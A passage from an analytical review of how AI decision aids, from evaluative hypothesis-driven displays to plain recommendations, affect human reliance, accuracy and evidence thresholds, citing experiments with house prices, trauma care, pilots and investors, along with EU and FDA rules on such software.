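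The error disappears if the doctor compares two named diseases, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, because neither side is then a mixture. This favours the direct comparisons that Miller wants aids to offer. But comparing every pair is impractical with hundreds of diseases, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues doubt that anyone could interpret the evidence for one disease against 999 others. They suggest working in stages, for instance explaining first why an infection is viral and not bacterial, then which family of viruses it belongs to, and finally why it is this disease and not a similar one.

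### An experiment with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested evaluative AI with 302 online participants. Each participant saw 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, and divided 100 points among three answers (a low, medium or high price) according to how likely they thought each was. They knew six facts about each house, including its age, its location and how well it was built. Coloured bars showed them the weights of evidence for each price range, which came from a simple model that treats the facts as independent.

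The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of the 12. They assigned participants to three groups:

- *Recommendation*: people saw the model's answer and the evidence for and against it.
- *Explanation only*: people saw the same evidence, but not which price range it referred to.
- *Hypothesis-driven*: people could see the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but not which one the model favoured.

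| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Two of the groups had no recommendation to follow, so for them "over-reliance" means choosing the same wrong answer as the hidden model. The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the others. The three groups took about the same time.

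Over-reliance was almost the same in the explanation-only and hypothesis-driven groups, neither of which saw a recommendation. This suggests that hiding the recommendation reduced over-reliance. Showing the evidence for all three prices then reduced under-reliance from 41% to 24%. But people in the explanation-only group had to guess what the bars were about, and many ignored them, so part of the hypothesis-driven display's advantage may be that its bars had labels.

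The improvement was also small. Someone who assigned a 50% probability to their chosen answer for every house would have had a Brier score of 0.25, better than the average of any group, so people in all three groups were too sure of themselves. Anyone who copied a wrong answer from the model or rejected a right one was wrong, so the reliance figures imply that the hypothesis-driven group chose the right price range at most 61% of the time, the recommendation group at most 54% and the explanation-only group at most 52%, compared with 50% for the model.

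The experiment had no group without AI and none that saw a recommendation along with the evidence for all three prices. It therefore can't show whether people benefit from the evidence about alternatives only when the recommendation is removed. These figures come from the earlier version of the paper; a later version is titled *From Evidence to Decision*.

### When the evidence misleads everyone

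Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to do the same task and explain each answer in writing. People in the hypothesis-driven group mentioned the evidence more often than people in the other groups, who tended to rely on the facts about the house and their own knowledge. The hypothesis-driven group also noticed when the model's prediction was uncertain. For one house, the evidence for a low price was about as strong as the evidence for a medium price, and one participant wrote that both "could be viable".

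Paying attention to the evidence hurt the participants' decisions when the evidence was wrong. For another house, every bar supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. They all chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

Hiding the recommendation doesn't help in such a case, because anyone who compares the bars can tell what the model would have recommended. An evaluative aid can show the doctor that the model's evidence is mixed, but not that the model's analysis of the case is wrong.

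Le and colleagues suggest letting people correct the AI by adjusting the weight of each finding to reflect its importance. For example, a dermatologist could give a weight of zero to dense hair around the lesion if the model had wrongly learned to associate it with one of the diseases. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a skin cancer prototype that goes further by letting the doctor remove a finding or move it from the supporting list to the opposing one. A heat map shows where in the photograph the AI found each piece of evidence. Findings the doctor has confirmed appear in blue and the rest in grey.

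This should work well when the AI has detected something that isn't there, such as an irregular edge that is really a pen mark. It would have helped less with the house, where people had no obvious reason to doubt any of the bars. A dermatologist knows what usually points to melanoma, so she might notice a finding on the wrong list, but she has to look for it, and she has little reason to look when the list agrees with her first idea.

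### How accurate can the AI be before a recommendation is better?

Le and colleagues tested their designs with a model that was wrong half the time, which suits a design that reduces over-reliance. Their figures make it possible to estimate what would happen with a better model. Compared with the recommendation, the hypothesis-driven display lowered over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.6 points. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the net reduction in reliance errors, in points, is

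20.6 × *e* − 6.6 × (1 − *e*)

The hypothesis-driven display would lead to fewer reliance errors than the recommendation only if the model's error rate, *e*, is above about 24%. If the model is wrong in half of all cases, people would make reliance errors in 39% of cases with the hypothesis-driven display and 46% with the recommendation. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, they would make them in 27% of cases with the hypothesis-driven display and 23% with the recommendation.

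A wrong answer is not always a reliance error as Le and colleagues describe it. For example, someone who rejects the model's "medium" may choose "low" when the right answer is "high". (Their formula is looser, and seems to count any wrong answer on the houses that the model got wrong.) The calculation also ignores confidence, which is where the hypothesis-driven group did best. The rates would probably change with a better model, since people learn to follow an aid when they see that it is usually right.

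The threshold is close to the 21% that the meal experiment implied for cognitive forcing. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### An independent test with incomes

Miller co-wrote the house-price study. Kornowicz, who did not work on it, reports less favourable results from a preregistered experiment in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). The 375 German participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, education and number of sick days, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for good estimates.

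| What participants had | Brier score | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is Kornowicz's version of evaluative AI, because participants decided which evidence to look at and when. This group had the worst average score, though the differences among the five groups could be due to chance. It also took significantly longer than the groups that had no help or saw only the AI's probability.

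Some participants did what Miller had feared. Only 63% opened the evidence for all four people. Those who did usually clicked both buttons within a few seconds, which looks more like revealing a complete explanation than testing a hypothesis. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned three of the 20 facts on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz thinks people in the evaluative group may have let the AI do some of their thinking, even though it gave them no answer. They may also have mentioned fewer facts because they had the AI to write about too, and half of them mentioned it.

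But this was a poor test of what most distinguishes evaluative AI from an explained recommendation. There were only two possible answers, so all the evidence for a high income was also evidence against a low one, and participants had no neglected alternative to explore. The model, with a Brier score of 0.178 on the same cases, was also at most slightly better than people working alone, so there was little to gain from using it well. Each person made only four estimates, so the averages were noisy. Kornowicz planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could easily have missed one as small as the effect in the house-price study.

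### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two designs can lead to the same number of errors but different kinds. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a difference using word puzzles. Participants judged whether a proposed theme was present among 16 words, which included misleading words that seemed to fit. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI help came from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and the researchers selected its answers so that 70% were right. The analysis covers 290 people from the UK.

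Benk and Miller used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. It starts from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is how often people say yes when the theme is there, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often they say yes when it isn't. The two measures are

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

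The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 16% becomes −1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A higher *c* means that people demand more evidence before they say yes, and a *c* of zero means that they lean neither way. Three doctors deciding whether lesions are melanomas might have these results:

| | Melanomas called melanoma | Other lesions called melanoma | Sensitivity | Criterion |
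|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about saying yes | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Quick to say yes | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |

All three are equally good at telling melanomas from other lesions. They differ in which mistake they would rather make.

In the experiment, neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the designs. Decision times did, from an average of 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation to 48.5 seconds with the hypothesis-driven design. For 100 decisions, that adds up to an extra 33 minutes. The criterion differed too:

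| Design | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation, with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, with no recommendation | −0.09 (could be due to chance) |

People who saw a recommendation therefore needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Among those given a plain or explained recommendation, this criterion also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Letting people explore alternatives alongside a recommendation did not prevent the shift. This supports Miller's view that the recommendation itself causes the harm, although the shift may not be harmful.

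Benk and Miller conclude that the hypothesis-driven design keeps people's standards of evidence where they would be without AI. That goes a little beyond the results, because the shift in standards with this design may not differ from the shift with a plain recommendation. The two estimates are only 0.10 apart, and each has a standard error of 0.06.

Sensitivity improved with practice in every group, and most in the hypothesis-driven group. If a larger experiment confirmed that difference, it would matter for trainees and fit Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learn more when they have to draw the conclusion themselves.

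### Is needing less evidence a bad thing?

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". They have in mind a forensic analyst who matches digital files to a suspect, for whom a lower threshold means more false accusations. But the baseline criterion in their analysis was 1.16, which is very cautious. Someone with that criterion and a sensitivity of 1 would find 25% of the real themes and accept 5% of the false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34, the largest shift in the experiment, would raise those figures to 37% and 9%. If half of the proposed themes were real, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%.

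This is only an illustration. The 1.16 is a baseline from a statistical model, not the average of the group without AI, and the real groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But it shows that a lower threshold can be an improvement when people start out too reluctant to say yes. If an AI recommends yes more often than they would choose it, and is right 70% of the time, their threshold might shift simply because they are using good advice.

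The best threshold depends on how common the condition is and on how bad each mistake would be. If *p* is the share of cases in which yes is the right answer, and a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion that does the least harm is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/(*p* × *r*)] ÷ *d′*

Consider a doctor with a sensitivity of 2 in a clinic where 20% of lesions are melanomas. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, her best criterion is −1.3, which means she should be very quick to say yes. For a forensic analyst with the same sensitivity and 20% true matches, the best criterion is +1.8 if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss. A recommendation that lowered both criteria might help the doctor's patients and harm the analyst's suspects.

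An unaided person's threshold isn't automatically the right one, so preserving it is not a goal in itself. Benk and Miller's stronger point is that accuracy can hide a shift in the threshold. A hospital that replaced one display with another could make the same number of correct diagnoses without noticing that it was doing more biopsies and missing fewer cancers, or the reverse.

### Lay people and experts

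Benk and Miller also report that experts were just as susceptible to the shift as novices. But their participants were lay people, and the "experts" were those who knew more about the kind of thing the puzzles required. They had higher sensitivity but about the same criterion as everyone else. To show that knowledge gives no protection, the researchers would need to compare how far a recommendation shifted the criterion of people who knew a lot and people who knew little. A similar average criterion isn't enough to show this, and it is even weaker evidence about a dermatologist with 20 years of practice.

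The house-price and income experiments tested lay people too. They may not be a fair test of evaluative AI, which Miller designed for people who can form a good first hypothesis and recognise evidence that contradicts it. Someone who has never valued a house in Iowa has no hypothesis to test, and will tend to add up the bars. A dermatologist might have used the same display to check a specific doubt, and spotted bars that made no sense.

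Experience could also make the display less useful. A specialist already knows that asymmetry suggests melanoma, so a list of findings she has already seen may add nothing, whereas the model's 48% is based on thousands of lesions she has never seen. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could give dermatologists photographs of lesions with confirmed diagnoses and compare three displays: the recommendation with its evidence, the evidence for every diagnosis, and both together. If doctors did best with both, evaluative AI's evidence would be worth adding, but the recommendation would not need to be removed.

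## Which design suits which decision?

Miller limits evaluative AI to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. His case for limiting it by stakes is stronger than his case for limiting it by frequency. The best design also depends on how much time the person has, how accurate the system is compared with the person, how easily someone can check the answer, and what the person already knows.

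In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, the hypothesis-driven design took about 20 seconds longer per decision than a plain recommendation. Suppose it also added 20 seconds to a doctor's diagnosis of each skin lesion, and that seeing the evidence prevented one wrong diagnosis per 100 lesions. Doctors would then spend about 33 extra minutes for each error prevented, which is worthwhile to avoid a missed melanoma but too long to avoid a misfiled email.

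The extra time per error is the same whether a clinic sees 50 lesions a year or 20,000. But the larger clinic would need an extra 111 hours a year, which it may not have. It would also collect enough results to find out whether its doctors improve on the system's answers, and if they don't, it could let the system decide.

Time pressure is another limit, beyond the two Miller gives. A surgeon deciding whether an injured child needs blood faces high stakes, but she doesn't have time to examine one hypothesis after another.

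### Two minutes to decide

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI support for this kind of emergency with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US health systems. In each of 12 simulated cases based on real injured children, the clinicians decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. A recorded voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds, and the clinician then had 30 more seconds to answer.

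In three cases, the clinician had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also showed risk predictions and recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so that nine of the 12 recommendations each clinician saw were right and three were wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had no clear effect (1.26 times, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.98). The two kinds of support did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations to the information improved decisions. Neither slowed clinicians down.

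Many clinicians didn't wait for the recommendation:

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Saw it and decided correctly | 132 | 36 |
| Saw it and decided wrongly | 69 | 34 |
| Saw it and ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| All decisions | 306 | 102 |

In a third of the decisions, the clinician had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians decided correctly 65% of the time when they saw a right recommendation and 51% of the time when they saw a wrong one. But the wrong recommendations all concerned borderline decisions, which clinicians found much harder anyway. When the researchers allowed for this, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

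Most clinicians who stayed had already answered, so the recommendation worked like the update design in the meal experiment. It did little harm but left most errors in place. Clinicians corrected 15 of the 66 wrong decisions that were followed by a right recommendation, and abandoned only two of the 31 right decisions that were followed by a wrong one.

The accuracy figures suggest that something besides the recommendations helped:

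| | Final answers chosen during the report | Final answers chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% correct | 55% correct |
| Information | 55% correct | 65% correct |
| Information and recommendations | 64% correct | 68% correct |

Clinicians' early answers were nine points more accurate in the cases that later included a recommendation, even though the two AI displays showed the same kind of information until the report ended. Some clinicians moved from the first column to the second by correcting a wrong early answer, but probably too few to explain the whole gap, and the rest may be due to chance.

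Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, while 12 had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". Others feared legal trouble if they overrode the AI and the patient did badly. A surgical resident said that, as a junior doctor, they might be afraid to go against it.

An earlier recommendation would reach more clinicians before they decide, but the system would have less information to base it on. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision instead of after. That favours a plain, early recommendation for urgent decisions, provided the system can already make a good one. When it can't, Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that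 the system could help the surgeon decide whether to wait for a scan by estimating how likely the scan is to change the recommendation, how long it would take, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime.

### Starting before the emergency

People have time to prepare for some urgent decisions. Airline pilots, for instance, keep track of nearby airports during a normal flight in case they have to divert. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared a system that recommends airports in an emergency with one that provides "continuous support", helping pilots prepare throughout the flight. Continuous support lets pilots reason forwards from the situation to a decision, whereas a recommendation makes them reason backwards from the system's answer.

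Thirty-two professional pilots flew three scenarios in a simulator, with eight pilots using each version of the system. In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The system favoured nearby Hanover but didn't account for other Hamburg-bound flights also diverting there. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | During normal flight | During the emergency | Over-reliant pilots |
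|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No display | Facts about each airport | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No display | Up to three recommended airports, with problems highlighted | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Possible problems at each airport | Problems relevant to this emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Possible problems at each airport | Recommendations, with problems highlighted | 3 of 8 |

Only the version with recommendations alone differed significantly from no AI. The groups were too small to show that continuous support causes less over-reliance than recommendations.

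A system can steer people without recommending anything. In the study with pilots, the system highlighted slightly wet runways at Berlin in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runways as harmless, and seven of the eight chose Berlin. Many pilots who saw the red highlights also thought the runways were safe, but found the colour hard to ignore. An evaluative aid for lesions could similarly steer people away from the right diagnosis by highlighting a trivial finding as evidence against it.

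Continuous support was most useful in the second scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Five of the eight pilots who had continuous support without recommendations used a plan they had made before the emergency. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Those with both already had an airport in mind and could use the recommendation to confirm it, whereas the others had to check the recommendation from scratch. Nearly every pilot in all four groups chose Casablanca, so the support affected how fast pilots decided more than which airport they chose.

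Preparation helped less when the situation no longer matched what the pilots had prepared for. In the first scenario, an engine failed, and the aircraft had moved a long way by the time they had dealt with it. In the third, they had prepared for an urgent landing, but when Hamburg closed they had plenty of time and needed an airport convenient for the passengers.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's main benefit was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have to gather from several places. Even the version without AI provided this overview. A designer who assumes people need help choosing may therefore miss that they mostly need help gathering this information.

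### Feedback on the person's own reasons

A third alternative to recommending an answer is for the AI to comment on a plan the person has already made. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with investment, where no single choice is right for everyone. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. They used two assistants, both based on the language model GPT-4o. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked them to write down their plan and the reasons for it, then inserted comments into their text. For example, when one participant planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds, the assistant pointed out that the two had different focuses and could complement each other.

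| | Recommendations | Feedback on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

The researchers ran no significance tests, and the differences in the portfolios were small compared with the variation between people. People spread their investments slightly better across countries after feedback, and slightly better across industries after recommendations. Reicherts and colleagues interpret the drop from 86% to 43% as a sign that recommendations made people too confident. That is possible, but satisfaction also depended on fund prices the researchers had invented.

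Feedback seemed to help most when people were still making up their minds. Those who had worked out a detailed plan tended to defend it, and one admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's may have become committed in the same way. An aid could instead ask for a rough idea and a list of doubts, which would take less time to write than a detailed plan and be easier to give up.

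This design could help with value, the criterion that all of Miller's designs fail. A patient who writes "I'd rather have a scar than worry for three months" gives the aid information that no image classifier could infer. But the experiment didn't test this, because participants invested for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old rather than for themselves. The assistant also commented mainly on risk and diversification, so people who cared about the latest market news found it too general.

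### What one session leaves out

The investors used each assistant once, and the pilots made only three decisions. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects that researchers need to measure when people use an aid repeatedly. Suppose a hospital group assigns its dermatologists at random and measures their accuracy after a year:

| Dermatologists | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 70% |
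| Have just received it for the first time | 80% |
| Have used it all year | 76% |
| Used it all year and have just lost it | 65% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 80 − 70 = 10 points. The *habituation effect* is the change with repeated use, here 76 − 80 = −4 points. The *global effect* is the difference between having the aid throughout and never having it. It equals the immediate and habituation effects combined, here 10 − 4 = 6 points. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have lost the aid and people who never had it, here 65 − 70 = −5 points. A negative value means people have become worse at doing the task unaided.

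A single session with new users measures something close to the immediate effect. In this example, it would overstate the aid's lasting benefit and miss the loss of skill. A single session can also understate the benefit, if an aid confuses people at first but helps once they are used to it. This may be more likely with evaluative AI, which gives people more to learn than a recommendation does. If an aid is confusing at first, Wang and Baiocchi suggest training people before they use it on real cases. If the benefit fades instead, they suggest retraining people or offering help only in cases where it is likely to be useful.

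Wang and Baiocchi also calculate how far wrong a trial can go if it switches the aid on and off from case to case while people come to agree with the aid more often. If the trial is long, its estimate of the aid's effect on accuracy will be too low by

(1 − *p*) × (2*a* − 1) × *b*

where *p* is the share of cases with the aid, *a* is the aid's accuracy, and *b* is how much constant use would raise agreement. If people have the aid in half of the cases, it is right 80% of the time and constant use would raise agreement by 10 points, the error is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 points. People see the aid only half as often as they would in normal use, so they develop only half the habit.

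In this model, the growing habit of agreeing with the AI makes people more accurate, because the advice is usually right and the habit applies equally to right and wrong advice. Wang and Baiocchi still call this habit automation bias. A hospital could therefore see accuracy improve over the year while its doctors examined each answer less carefully.

The staggered trials that Wang and Baiocchi recommend would avoid this error, but they need many decision makers. In one set of simulations, a staggered trial needed at least about 175 to give better estimates than case-by-case randomisation when past use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Few specialties could supply that many for a trial.

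The need for practice also complicates Miller's preference for using evaluative AI on infrequent decisions. A doctor who uses a complicated display twice a year will always be a beginner with it. One pilot said of emergencies that people need to know a system before they rely on it under pressure. Continuous support solves this problem by giving pilots a reason to use the system on ordinary flights.

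### Accuracy, checking and expertise

The more accurate the system is compared with the person, the stronger the case for a recommendation. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, the hypothesis-driven design would have reduced reliance errors only if the model had been wrong in more than about 24% of cases. But even when a system is more accurate on average, a person may have information about a particular case that it lacks. The pilots' system was good at comparing runways, weather and fuel but didn't account for traffic, so a pilot who considered traffic could improve on its answer.

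An explained recommendation is more attractive when it is easy to check, because people are more likely to make the effort. They also have to know what to check. Pilots could ask air traffic control about the traffic at Hanover, and the researchers had told them all that the AI considered only what was in the table. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still chose Hanover without considering traffic. Displaying "traffic not included" beside the recommendation might have prompted them to ask. In the interviews, 17 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system's figures covered, while only a few asked how it weighted them.

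Expertise helps people recognise a bad answer, but it didn't protect these pilots. The trauma clinicians, also professionals, rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. The tasks were very different, but it may have helped that most of the clinicians answered before the recommendation appeared, while the pilots saw it as soon as they began to compare airports. If so, experts benefit from working out their own answer first. A novice with no good first idea has less to lose from seeing the recommendation straight away, unless the purpose is to learn.

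No experiment described here compares all the designs on the same decision. The following table suggests which design to test first in a hospital, based on the evidence so far.

| Decision | Important features | Design to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting thousands of skin photographs into urgent and routine | High volume; system more accurate than the staff | Recommendation, or automatic sorting with random checks |
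| Finding a past test result in a long medical record | Answer easy to check | Recommendation with a link to the original entry |
| Estimating a risk from a few recorded facts | Doctor often knows a relevant fact that the model lacks | Interpretable model |
| Diagnosing a doubtful lesion | Time to think; specialist often right where the system is wrong | Specialist's own diagnosis first, then evidence for and against each option |
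| Treating a severely injured patient | Very little time; facts still arriving | Running summary, with a recommendation as soon as it is reliable |

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to write some of these distinctions into rules. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret and override a system's output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

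Article 14 doesn't specify which design a provider should use or mention under-reliance. Awareness of bias is also a weak safeguard, since the medical research that Buçinca and colleagues cite suggests that teaching doctors about bias helps less than changing what they have to do. For systems that identify people from a face or other physical trait, the article does require two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

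These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing loan applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In the United States, the form of the output can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions. One is that the software must not analyse medical images, so a classifier for photographs of lesions is a device however it displays its output. A points table into which the doctor enters her own findings could qualify for the exclusion. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision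 Support Software* (2026), the software must also support or give recommendations to a health professional, and she must be able to independently review the basis for them instead of relying primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets the law as requiring a list of options. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the agency reasons, much as Miller does, that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, especially when they have to act quickly. Critics replied, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, that developers had to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines pointed to one best option.

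In January 2026, the FDA relaxed how it enforces this requirement. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has changed only what it intends to enforce, not its interpretation of the law. Software that makes urgent predictions can still need FDA review before going on sale. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* gives the example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

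The experiments give only limited support to a rule favoring lists of recommendations. The pilots' system recommended up to three airports, but most of the pilots who saw only its recommendations still over-relied on the first. Requiring software to show the basis for its recommendations has a similar weakness, because doctors may not review it. In the trauma experiment, clinicians often moved on before a recommendation appeared.

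The new exception also depends on the term "clinically appropriate," which the FDA hasn't defined. For the lesion with a 5% chance of melanoma, the better choice between a biopsy and waiting depended on the patient's values. If both are clinically appropriate, software that displays only "biopsy" would fall outside the exception. If the FDA accepts a profession's usual threshold for a biopsy as the only appropriate one, the same software could qualify, and the patient might never learn that waiting was an option.
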